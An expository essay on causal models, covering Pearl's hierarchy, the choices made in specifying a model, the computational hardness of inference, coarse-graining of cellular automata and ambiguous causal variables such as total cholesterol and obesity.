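# Limits of causal models: how abstraction makes causes computable and what it loses

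## Causal models and the choices made in specifying them

A causal model is a simplified description of a system that people use to work out what would happen if someone changed part of it. Epidemiologists build them to estimate the effects of a drug, and economists build them to estimate the effects of a price rise. Correlations alone are not enough for this. A barometer's needle falls when air pressure falls, but pushing the needle down does not lower the pressure.

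No model can include everything in a real system, so whoever builds one has to pick some variables, group different situations together and leave some influences out. Researchers in philosophy of science, statistics and control theory study when such a reduced model still gives the right answer about an action, how wrong it is otherwise, and how the error affects someone trying to control the system.

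The usual formal tool is the structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, an equation that calculates each variable's value from those of its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the factors left outside the model. Equations of this type seem to go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) note in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. The current framework owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

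### Two light bulbs and a window

A very small example comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. A room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains. The variables B1 and B2 are 1 when the corresponding bulb shines and 0 when it does not, and L is 1 when there is light in the room. The equations are:

B1 = E1  
B2 = E2  
L = OR(B1, B2, E3)

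The outside factors are E1 and E2, which stand for whatever turns the bulbs on, and E3, which can stand for daylight through the window. Each is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, in that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the model says that bulbs light the room but not that light in the room switches on the bulbs.

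Observing means leaving the model unchanged and calculating probabilities from it. The room is dark only if all three sources are off, so it is light with probability 7/8. Someone who sees that bulb 1 is off should lower that probability to 3/4. Someone who finds the room dark can be certain that bulb 1 is off.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Setting B1 to 0 this way is written do(B1 = 0), and in the room it could mean unscrewing bulb 1. In the model, B1 = 0 replaces the equation B1 = E1, and everything else stays the same. The room is then light with probability 3/4, the same as if we had only observed that the bulb was off.

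That agreement depends on the wiring. Suppose one switch works both bulbs. If we see that bulb 1 is off, we know that bulb 2 is off too, so light can come only from the window and its probability drops to 1/2. Unscrewing bulb 1 doesn't affect bulb 2, so the probability of light under the intervention is still 3/4.

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened on a particular occasion if something had been different. For example, if bulb 1 was shining, bulb 2 was off and the room was light under the original wiring, would the room have been light without bulb 1? The standard calculation has three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the evidence to update the outside factors: E1 was 1, E2 was 0, and E3 is still a coin toss, since bulb 1 already accounts for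 the light. Action replaces the equation for B1 with B1 = 0. Prediction runs the altered model with the updated factors and gives a probability of 1/2 that the room would have been light. Unscrewing bulb 1 at a random moment gave 3/4, and the answer here is lower only because we know bulb 2 was off.

### What data cannot settle

Pearl arranged these three kinds of question in a hierarchy, with observation at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. A complete structural causal model is enough to answer all three, but investigators hardly ever have one and work from data instead. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observations generally do not determine what interventions would do, and experiments generally do not determine counterfactuals.

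Their example is a medical treatment. Imagine records in which half the patients got the treatment, half of all patients survived, and survival was equally common in both groups. At least three different models fit those records perfectly (the labels here are only for convenience):

| Model | Survival if everyone gets the treatment | Survival if nobody does | One patient took it and died. Would they have lived without it? |
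|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |
| Missed patients | 3/4 | 1/2 | No |
| Opposite reactions | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

In the "missed patients" model, the treatment would save a quarter of the population, but because of the hidden factors that determine who gets it, those people never do. No quantity of records would reveal this, but a randomised trial would, because it breaks the link between the hidden factors and the treatment. However, the trial cannot distinguish "no effect" from "opposite reactions", where half the patients survive only with the treatment and the other half only without it. A court deciding whether the treatment killed someone would need to know which of the two is true.

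Observational data can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a population in which a quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant people develop a certain symptom, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug when they see it. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The drug looks effective because it mostly goes to people who were likely to live anyway.

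In the theorem, "generally" means that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that a lower level of the hierarchy determines a higher one is zero. Exceptions exist, such as some models whose relationships are fully deterministic. The theorem also concerns data alone, and someone who already knows part of the causal structure, such as which variables influence which, can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from observations.

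*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general cannot be verified statistically. Knowing the order in which the variables occur is not enough to make the inference possible. The modeller therefore has to make some decisions that the data cannot settle.

### The choices in a specification

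The specification of a model is the full set of those decisions. Even the light-bulb model involves seven, and each one shuts something out.

| Choice | In the room | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Two bulbs and the light | The switch, the wiring, the people |
| Values | On or off | Dimmed or flickering bulbs |
| Links | From the bulbs to the light | A sensor that turns the bulbs off in daylight |
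| Equations | Any one source is enough | Two bulbs being brighter than one |
| Outside factors | Three independent coin tosses | People turning on lamps because it is getting dark |
| Time scale | A single moment | Dusk, or a bulb that takes a minute to warm up |
| Allowed interventions | Removing bulbs | Using the switch, hanging a curtain |

Variables usually get the most attention, because nothing can count as a cause in a model unless it has a variable. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) gives the example of a forest fire model that has variables for lightning and an arsonist's match but none for unattended campfires. Under that model, a campfire cannot be identified as the cause, even if one started the fire. The modeler also has to choose where the causal chain starts. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who names smoking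 as the cause of a disease has decided to ignore earlier factors, such as whether a farmer chose to grow tobacco.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, since there is no uniquely correct list. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, however, the world determines which equations are right, because the equations describe the results of interventions, which someone can in principle check. If either lightning or a match is enough to burn the forest, the equation is F = max(L, M). If the fire needs both, it is F = min(L, M). Removing the match while lightning strikes would show which equation is right, because the forest would still burn under the first but not under the second.

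Their best-known example, which they take from the philosopher Ned Hall, has two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. A model with three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) treats the children identically, so both throws count as causes. Adding two variables for whether each child's rock hits the bottle makes Suzy's throw the only cause. Yet both models make the same predictions about what happens to the bottle if someone stops either child, or both, from throwing. The three-variable model is therefore adequate for working out how to protect the bottle, but not for deciding which child to blame.

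The values chosen for a variable can be inadequate in the same way. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a man whose front door is stuck, so that only a hard shove opens it. A variable with two values, shove or no shove, is enough to predict whether the door opens. If he has also forgotten to disarm a burglar alarm that goes off at any touch, a modeller who wants to predict the alarm as well needs a third value for a gentle push, which would set off the alarm without opening the door.

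The choice of time scale is easier to overlook. A chemist may model a reaction as it unfolds or only the final proportions of its products, and Rubenstein and colleagues treat these as two models of one system at different levels of detail. The model of final proportions cannot represent an intervention that depends on timing, such as adding an ingredient halfway through.

Researchers disagree about which interventions a model should allow. Structural causal models normally let the user set any variable in the model. The rival potential-outcomes tradition, associated with the statistician Donald Rubin, follows the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and allows only some interventions. Ibeling and Icard (2023) argue in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* that this difference matters for method but is not essential to the theory, since a structural model can represent a potential-outcomes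 model that permits fewer interventions, if certain consistency conditions hold. A related problem is that some interventions are ambiguous, because people can carry them out in several ways that have different effects.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest testing a model by adding variables and checking whether the causal verdict stabilizes. If it keeps changing, a lawyer would be right to challenge the model. The test is sensible but incomplete, because nobody can try every possible addition. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) still described building a good model as more of an art than a science.

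### Four ways to depart from the system

A model can leave out detail without being wrong. For example, Rubenstein and colleagues put the number of particles in a litre of gas at around 10^22. That is far too many to measure or track one by one, so people describe the gas by its temperature and pressure.

Abstraction means dropping detail. For example, an enormous number of particle arrangements share the same temperature and pressure. The rule that assigns each arrangement its temperature and pressure is an abstraction map. Someone who only wants to know about temperature and pressure may lose nothing they need when the other details are dropped.

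Idealisation means assuming something false on purpose. For example, an ideal gas has particles that take up no room and do not attract each other, although real particles do both. Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, defines an idealisation as a different system, often imaginary, whose properties describe the real system inexactly.

An approximation, in Norton's usage, is an inexact description of the real system itself and doesn't introduce an imaginary one. The ideal gas law, which is exactly true of an ideal gas, is an approximation when applied directly to a litre of real gas. For practical purposes an approximation also needs a bound on its error, such as a pressure that is right to within 1%. The difference from idealisation matters for the limits that concern Norton, such as those physicists take when they let the number of particles grow without bound. The system at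 the limit can have unexpected or even contradictory properties. In that case there is no ideal system to reason about, and only the approximation is available.

A model is misspecified when it differs from the system in a way that changes the answer to the question being asked. The same assumption can therefore be a harmless idealisation for one question and a misspecification for another. For example, the ideal gas model assumes that particles do not attract each other. This works for predicting the pressure of a warm, thin gas, but not for predicting what happens if someone keeps cooling it, because a real gas turns to liquid and an ideal gas never does.

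In statistics the mismatch is often less visible. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020) gives an example in which one variable raises an outcome partly through an intermediate variable. Adding the intermediate variable to the regression produces an estimate of −0.94 for an effect that is actually positive. Including every available variable gives −0.01, or practically no effect. Both estimates are wrong because the regressions impose the wrong links between the variables, even though the data and arithmetic are correct.

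Philosophers disagree about when an idealisation is legitimate. On one established view, which *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* attributes to Ernan McMullin, a false assumption that makes a model easier to compute is legitimate as long as scientists could in principle replace it later. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that this standard picture of removing idealisations is itself too idealised, and that scientists have other ways of showing that a model supports inferences about the world. For causal models, the narrower practical question is whether the false assumption changes what the model predicts under the interventions of interest.

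### Complex systems, entropy and mutual information

A complex system is one with many interacting parts, whose joint behaviour nobody can work out by studying each part alone. Even twenty parts that are each on or off have 1,048,576 joint states and 190 pairs that might interact.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a system's state, in bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the states, where p is the probability of each. A bulb that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The room, which is lit with probability 7/8, has a lower entropy, about 0.54 bits, because guessing that it is lit is usually right.

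Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Knowing whether bulb 1 is on cuts the average uncertainty about the light from 0.54 to 0.41 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.14 bits when calculated from the unrounded values.

Both measures belong to the bottom level of the hierarchy when they are computed from observations. In the "missed patients" model, the mutual information between treatment and survival is zero in the records, although treating everyone would raise survival from 1/2 to 3/4. Bits can also measure how much longer a causal description is than a statistical one. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models for which a fixed number of bits can be enough to encode every observational answer, whatever the model's size, while the number of bits needed for the answers about interventions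 grows with the square of that size.

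## Why a full causal description is too costly to compute

For most real systems, it is impossible to avoid the choices in a specification by writing down every variable, value and causal link, for three separate reasons. Some quantities are unmeasurable, such as the position of every particle in a litre of gas. Others are intractable, which means that a computer could work them out in principle but would need far too much time or memory. Others are uncomputable, which means that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Better instruments do not make intractable quantities easier to compute, and faster computers do not make uncomputable ones computable.

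### How quickly the description grows

A system of 40 variables that are each on or off has 2^40 joint states, or about 10^12. A full table of observations gives a probability to every one of them, and each further variable doubles the table. A full causal description also needs a separate table for each intervention. The user of a model can leave each variable alone, turn it on or turn it off, so there are 3^40 possible interventions, or about 10^19.

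A causal graph makes the description much smaller if each variable has only a few direct causes. The probability of a joint state is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

An on/off variable with three on/off causes needs a probability of being on for each of the 2^3 = 8 combinations of their values. Forty such variables need at most 40 × 8 = 320 numbers. If the outside factors are independent, the same numbers are enough to compute the effect of any intervention, since do(X = x) replaces only the probabilities for X.

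This saving loses no accuracy if no variable really has more than three direct causes. Otherwise the modeller has to move the remaining causes into the outside factors, and the loss can be large. Imagine a hallway light with four switches, where flipping any one of them always turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. If a model includes three of the switches and treats the fourth as a coin toss, the light is on with probability 1/2 for every setting of the three, so nobody could tell from those probabilities that the switches do anything. If the omitted cause also affects another variable in the model, the outside factors are no longer independent, and the model can get the effects of interventions wrong, as happened with the harmful drug that looked beneficial.

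The modeller may not know the causal graph, and the number of possible graphs grows rapidly with the number of variables. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow, which gives 27 graphs. Two of these contain a cycle, in which each variable indirectly causes itself, so 25 are acyclic. There are 29,281 acyclic graphs for five variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. A computer checking a billion graphs a second would take more than 130 years to finish the ten-variable graphs.

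### Small models can still be hard to use

A Bayesian network is a graph of this kind together with its tables of probabilities. Even if the tables are small, getting an answer from them, such as the probability of a disease given two symptoms, still takes calculation. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for everything in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

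As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the proof works because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a host wants Ann or Bob to come to dinner, wants Carl there if Ann comes, and does not want Bob and Carl together. The network has a variable for each guest, set by a separate coin toss, a variable for each of the host's wishes, and a final variable that is 1 if all the wishes hold. Two of the eight possible guest lists work (Ann with Carl, or Bob alone), so the final variable is 1 with probability 1/4. If no list worked, the probability would be zero. Anyone who can calculate the probability can tell whether any guest list works, and no known method does that quickly for every puzzle with hundreds of guests.

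The network in this construction can be sparse. Each wish needs to involve only three guests, and extra variables can combine the wishes two at a time, so no variable has more than three direct causes. Limiting the number of direct causes therefore shortens the description but doesn't make the calculation easy. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* similarly proves that finding the most probable state of all the variables remains NP-hard even when the description grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

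Cooper's result is about the worst case among networks of any shape. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out that some classes of network are much easier, and chains and simple trees are familiar examples. An intervention changes only one table in the network, so predicting its effect is the same kind of calculation, with the same difficulty and the same exceptions.

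Approximation does not generally help. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these conditional probabilities is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed margin or a fixed ratio. Huggins adds that randomised algorithms cannot do it quickly either, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. Simulation shows the difficulty. With 40 dinner guests, someone could toss the coins repeatedly, keep the runs in which all the wishes hold, and count how often Ann is present. If only one guest list works, it will come up about once in 10^12 runs. If none works, there will never be a run to keep, and Dagum and Chavez (1993) note in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that even determining whether a finite number of runs would be enough is NP-hard.

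Dagum and Luby (1997) show in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that how hard approximation is depends on extreme probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins describes the fast randomised algorithm they found for networks without such probabilities. The algorithm needs a moderate ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that a variable's direct causes can give each of its values. An alarm that goes off with probability 0.9 in a fire and 0.01 otherwise has a ratio of 90. In the room with two light bulbs, the ratio is infinite, because darkness has probability 1/2 when both bulbs are off and probability 0 when either shines. That room is small enough to calculate by hand, but large structural causal models often contain deterministic equations of this type and so do not meet the algorithm's requirement.

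Searching for the graph is hard too. David Chickering proved in 1996 that finding the graph that scores best on a set of data is NP-hard, even if each variable can have at most two direct causes. Practical programs mostly search only a small part of the possible graphs, so they may miss the best one.

Reasoning about causes is not fundamentally harder to compute than reasoning about probabilities alone, at least for the problem studied in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021). The problem is to decide whether any causal model makes every statement in a list true. The list might include "half the patients survived" and "three quarters would survive if everyone got the treatment". Mossé, Ibeling and Icard proved that a computer can efficiently translate this problem into a purely probabilistic one. Their result is compatible with the causal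 hierarchy theorem, which limits what can be inferred from data, however much computing power is available.

The difficulty depends on what the statements may contain. Formulas for causal effects often sum probabilities over all the values of a variable. Ibeling, Icard and Mossé (2024) extended the comparison to such sums in *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* and again found causal and probabilistic reasoning equally hard. But they found that the problem becomes undecidable if the statements can refer to unspecified values and there is no limit on how many values a variable may have, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every list of statements.

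### A particle whose future no program can predict

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes a mechanical system with undecidable behavior. A single particle bounces between curved mirrors, and its position, written as an endless string of binary digits, acts as the memory of a computer. On each pass, the mirrors change a few digits near the middle of the string and shift the whole string left or right. In one of Moore's examples, if the digits around the point are 1.10, they become 0.11 and the string shifts one place to the left. A particle that starts at …0001.1000… keeps returning to that position forever.

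With other arrangements of mirrors, the particle can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape for memory, which Alan Turing described in 1936. Some computations finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The first program's prediction would then be wrong.

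In Moore's system, finishing a computation corresponds to the particle entering a certain region, so no program can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever get there. This is true even when the starting point is known exactly, whereas in an ordinary chaotic system prediction fails because small measurement errors grow. Moore argued that virtually any question about the long-term motion is undecidable, including whether the particle will return to where it started.

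An individual case may still have an easy answer. If the particle does enter the region, a long enough simulation will show it. But there is no general way to be sure that a particle that has not entered yet never will. *Quanta Magazine*'s article *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes later results of the same kind, including a proof that no general method can determine whether a floating object in a certain idealised fluid will ever reach a given area.

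The proof needs a position with infinitely many digits, which no laboratory has, so there is a good objection to applying it to real systems. A finite system has a finite number of states, and someone could in principle list them all. The physicist David Wolpert told Quanta Magazine that these results "ultimately have no implications for humans". Other researchers replied that scientists need infinite theories to study finite things, as when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. The objection seems right about what is computable in principle, but predicting a finite system can still be intractable. A system with 300 on/off parts, for example, has about 2 × 10^90 states, far too many to list.

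It can also be impossible to determine in general whether a system is easy to predict. *On the predictability of coupled automata* (Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1991) studies collections of identical simple machines under a shared control rule. It shows that these collections divide sharply into those that are easy to predict and those that are hard, depending on whether the control rule is unaffected by swapping the machines' states around. No program can check this for every rule.

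### From high cost to lost distinctions

These obstacles lead to a short argument about models in general:

1. An exact description of most systems that people want to control takes more measurement, memory or computing time than they have.
2. A usable model of such a system must therefore merge some states or drop them.
3. Merging states loses the distinctions between them.
4. A lost distinction matters only if the answer someone wants depends on it.

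The cost of the full description does not tell us which questions a reduced model can still answer.

The hardness theorems give only limited support to the claim that a full causal description takes too much computation, because they concern worst cases, and a particular model may be a chain that a laptop handles instantly. The number of states and particles is better evidence. Heavy computation also doesn't always make a lossy merging necessary, since the 320 numbers for 40 variables lose nothing if the system really is that sparse. The claim about which distinctions matter is hard to apply because the modeller has to know in advance what people will want to ask.

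### A test on cellular automata

Cellular automata are a good test of the argument because researchers can compare the merged system with the full one exactly. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that are each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

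Some rules produce patterns that settle down quickly, while others produce patterns that look random. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most rules with complicated behavior are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding the state after a million steps requires running all million steps or doing an equally long calculation.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of size N and looked for a way to merge the states of a block so that the merged row would follow a rule of its own. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then merging had to give exactly the same result as merging first and running the coarse rule for one step. Because this requirement covers all starting rows,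 it also covers an intervention that changes some cells between two coarse steps.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including complicated ones. Their longer paper of 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, works through several cases:

| Rule | How the cells merge | What the coarse rule predicts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
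| 146, seemingly random | Three cells become black only if all three are black | How large black regions shrink | All the smaller patterns |
| 184, a simple model of traffic | Two cells become empty, half full or full | Where the traffic jams and empty stretches are | Which of two places a car occupies |
| 110, capable of any computation | Five cells become 1 only if they read 01010 | That this pattern never appears after the start | Practically everything else |

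The coarse version of rule 146 is rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black. A black region therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so we can calculate that a region 100 coarse cells wide will be gone after 50 coarse steps without running them. But the coarse version loses details that affect the original automaton. Changing a few of the original cells can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area for as long as the automaton runs, while the coarse row stays the same.

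Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail relevant if it affects the long-term behaviour of the original automaton, and irrelevant if it doesn't. For rule 110 with blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 block states by removing only irrelevant details, but the result was still as unpredictable as rule 110. A coarse rule can be simpler in kind than the original only if merging block states removes relevant details. Anyone who uses a simpler rule as a shortcut therefore loses the ability to answer some questions that have definite answers in the original automaton.

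The evidence that irreducible systems can have useful coarse descriptions is weaker than the figure of 240 suggests. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably undecidable, and the predictable version they found for it, which they called trivial, is a row that goes blank after one step. From then on it has zero entropy, so it carries no information about what rule 110 is doing. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as becoming "relatively simple and predictable" under coarse-graining, which is too generous. Rule 146 has a much more informative coarse version, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. A coarse-graining can pass the test for exact agreement without being informative, so *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, by Weeks, Polack and Stepney, used mutual information to distinguish between valid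 ones.

Israeli and Goldenfeld studied two better examples outside the 256 rules. The first automaton runs rule 110 and rule 128 side by side in the same cells. It is irreducible, but ignoring the rule 110 part leaves something predictable and not entirely trivial. This proves that an irreducible automaton can become predictable when some detail is ignored, although the two halves of this one don't affect each other. The second is a 14-state automaton that can imitate all others, for which they found a four-state version that correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure. But the automaton's designers had left part of its rule open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by leaving cells unchanged, which may have made persistent structures easier to find.

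The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so complicated behaviour doesn't explain why these rules couldn't be merged. The search may have stopped too early. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained with large enough blocks, and Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) found in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata* that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse version rises strongly with block size. Part of the support for the conjecture comes from trivial cases like the blank row. But Israeli and Goldenfeld saw a similar trend in artificial rules when they required each coarse colour to stand for half of the original states.

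Finding a coarse description also takes a lot of computation. There are 2^(2^N) ways to merge the states of a block of N cells into two colours, which for seven cells is about 3 × 10^38. Song and Grochow (2020) calculate in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that trying them one by one would take around 10^27 years, even at a millisecond each. Their method abandons a partly built merging as soon as it conflicts with the rule, and they used it to search all blocks of up to seven cells on an ordinary laptop. They found no two-colour version of the 16 remaining rules. It is still unknown whether any coarse version of these rules exists, or whether the search can in general avoid some brute force.

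## Which variables can serve as causes

Israeli and Goldenfeld could check their merged automata because they knew the rule that every cell follows. Doctors and economists, by contrast, usually start with a merged variable, such as total cholesterol or gross domestic product, and may know little about its parts. If the parts have different effects, setting the merged variable to a value is an ambiguous intervention, because different ways of setting it lead to different results.

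### Total cholesterol and heart disease

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that high cholesterol seems to cause heart disease and so recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers do not know that there are two kinds of cholesterol: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if exactly one is high, and high if both are.

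| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Probability of heart disease | Share with this profile and heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.192 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.256 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |

The last column adds up to 0.484, which is the rate of heart disease in the population. People with medium total cholesterol make up 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44 of the population. Those who also have heart disease make up 0.012 + 0.256 = 0.268. The rate among people with a medium total is therefore 0.268 / 0.44, or about 0.609. The rates for low and high totals are 0.4 and 0.3, so anyone who saw only the totals would think a medium level was the most dangerous.

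Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. With high HDL and low LDL, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, far below the population rate. With low HDL and high LDL, it is 0.8, far above that rate. The observed figure of 0.609 is wrong for both, and would be right only for a programme that gave 73% of people high LDL and the other 27% high HDL, which is the existing mix among people with a medium total.

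Spirtes and Scheines consider how someone should answer if asked for the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. That person could give both values for the effect, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching that level, or say that they can't tell. Giving one value without mentioning the other is misleading, and a randomised trial produces that answer.

Randomisation deals with hidden factors that determine who gets treated, but not with this ambiguity. Suppose everyone in the treated group gets the same drug, which produces a medium total by raising HDL. The trial will find a rate of about 0.1. Repeating it with the same drug will give about the same rate, and a larger trial will estimate that rate more precisely. Nothing in the results would indicate that another drug could produce the same total but a rate of 0.8. If someone then tested that drug, the trial would look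 like a failure to replicate the first. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden structure like this may be one reason some experiments are hard to repeat.

In their second case, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium total and 0.8 for a high total, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting the total to medium now gives a probability of 0.3 however the doctor does it. Because the effect is determinate, total cholesterol can serve as a cause of heart disease even though it is a mixture.

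Total cholesterol still can't serve as a cause of every illness. HDL also affects an illness that Spirtes and Scheines call Disease 1, whose probability is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL. A medium total can include either low or high HDL, so setting the total to medium could lead to either probability. Whether a variable can serve as a cause therefore depends on which effect someone wants to predict.

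Data on Disease 1 can help tell the two cases apart, even if nobody has measured HDL or LDL. In the first case, among people with medium total cholesterol, about 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without Disease 1, because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL. In the second case, the two percentages are equal because the total contains everything about cholesterol that matters for the heart.

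Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) explain in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that mixed variables can also mislead software that infers causal graphs from data. Spirtes and Scheines's example includes a second disease, Disease 2, which has a probability of 0.3 with low LDL and 0.8 with high LDL. In the whole population, the two diseases are unrelated: half of people have Disease 2 whether or not they have Disease 1. But among people with medium total cholesterol, 49% of those with Disease 1 also have Disease 2, compared with 78% of those without it. When two unrelated variables become related among people with the same value of a third, it is usually because both cause the third. Standard algorithms would therefore conclude that the diseases cause total cholesterol, when the components of cholesterol actually cause the diseases.

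Casini and colleagues propose a way to detect some of these variables. An ordinary effect usually has some outside factor that influences it and nothing else in the model. Total cholesterol has no such factor here, because anything that changes it must change HDL or LDL, and so also affects one of the diseases. Statistical methods can sometimes find this pattern, but only when the variables don't follow a normal distribution. The test also requires data on an effect of each component, so it would not work if the researchers had measured only Disease 1.

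### Whether obesity shortens life

Epidemiologists disagree about whether obesity has a similar problem. Many studies have compared death rates at different values of the body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and estimated that obesity has a strong effect on mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that these studies do not specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. Someone might reach a BMI of 20 through exercise, dieting or liposuction, and each method may affect lifespan differently. Hernán and Taubman suggest that, to inform policy, it may be better to study habits that people can change than obesity itself.

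The argument depends on consistency, the condition that someone who had a certain exposure, such as a BMI of 20, has the same outcome they would have had if an intervention had given them that exposure. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses breastfeeding as an example. Mothers who start breastfeeding differ in whether they continue for at least three months, whether they also use other food, and whether they give breast milk from a bottle. If a programme persuades more mothers to start, the mothers it persuades may breastfeed differently from those who chose to start on their own, and their babies may have different weights at three months.

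A more precise definition of the treatment helps, but even "three months of exclusive breastfeeding" leaves open whether the baby is fed from the breast or a bottle. Almost any treatment has several versions if one looks closely enough. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and others therefore don't require a single version. As Dong describes their position in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, the versions need only lead to sufficiently similar distributions of the outcome. Otherwise, an estimate can at best describe an average over some mix of versions, as the figure of 0.609 does for cholesterol.

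*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that requiring specified interventions rules out useful causal claims. This requirement would exclude obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and the BRCA1 gene variant as causes, although epidemiologists have long studied such states successfully. Epidemiologists could then study only interventions, and no longer the causes of disease.

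VanderWeele and others replied that an intervention has to be well defined but does not have to be something people can actually do. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, said that they had already acknowledged this, and asked what makes an intervention well defined. Nobody can list every detail of an intervention, so a researcher has to stop when the remaining differences no longer affect the outcome. Knowing when to stop therefore requires some causal knowledge already.

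In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), Pearl replied to Hernán and Taubman that the effect of obesity is defined by an ideal intervention that directly changes only obesity. Real interventions often have side effects, so studies of them can disagree even if obesity itself has one definite effect.

Dong builds on this by distinguishing two problems. Total cholesterol would be ambiguous even under an ideal intervention, because someone must still choose between HDL and LDL. Exercise, by contrast, affects mortality partly through weight and partly in other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a certain amount of weight lowers the risk of death by 2 percentage points, and that apart from weight loss, exercise lowers it by another 3 points and dieting by another 1. A trial of exercise would find a reduction of 5 points and a trial of dieting a reduction of 3, although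 weight loss contributed 2 points in both. Researchers who knew the effects of exercise and dieting apart from weight loss could subtract them.

They may not have the data to do this. Dong accepts that Hernán and Taubman would then still be right to call the interventions ill defined, but argues that they haven't shown that obesity itself has inconsistent effects. Whether it does depends on how body fat causes disease, which physiologists are still studying. Dong also points out that obesity is easier to monitor than people's habits and can be more useful for predicting mortality across a whole country.

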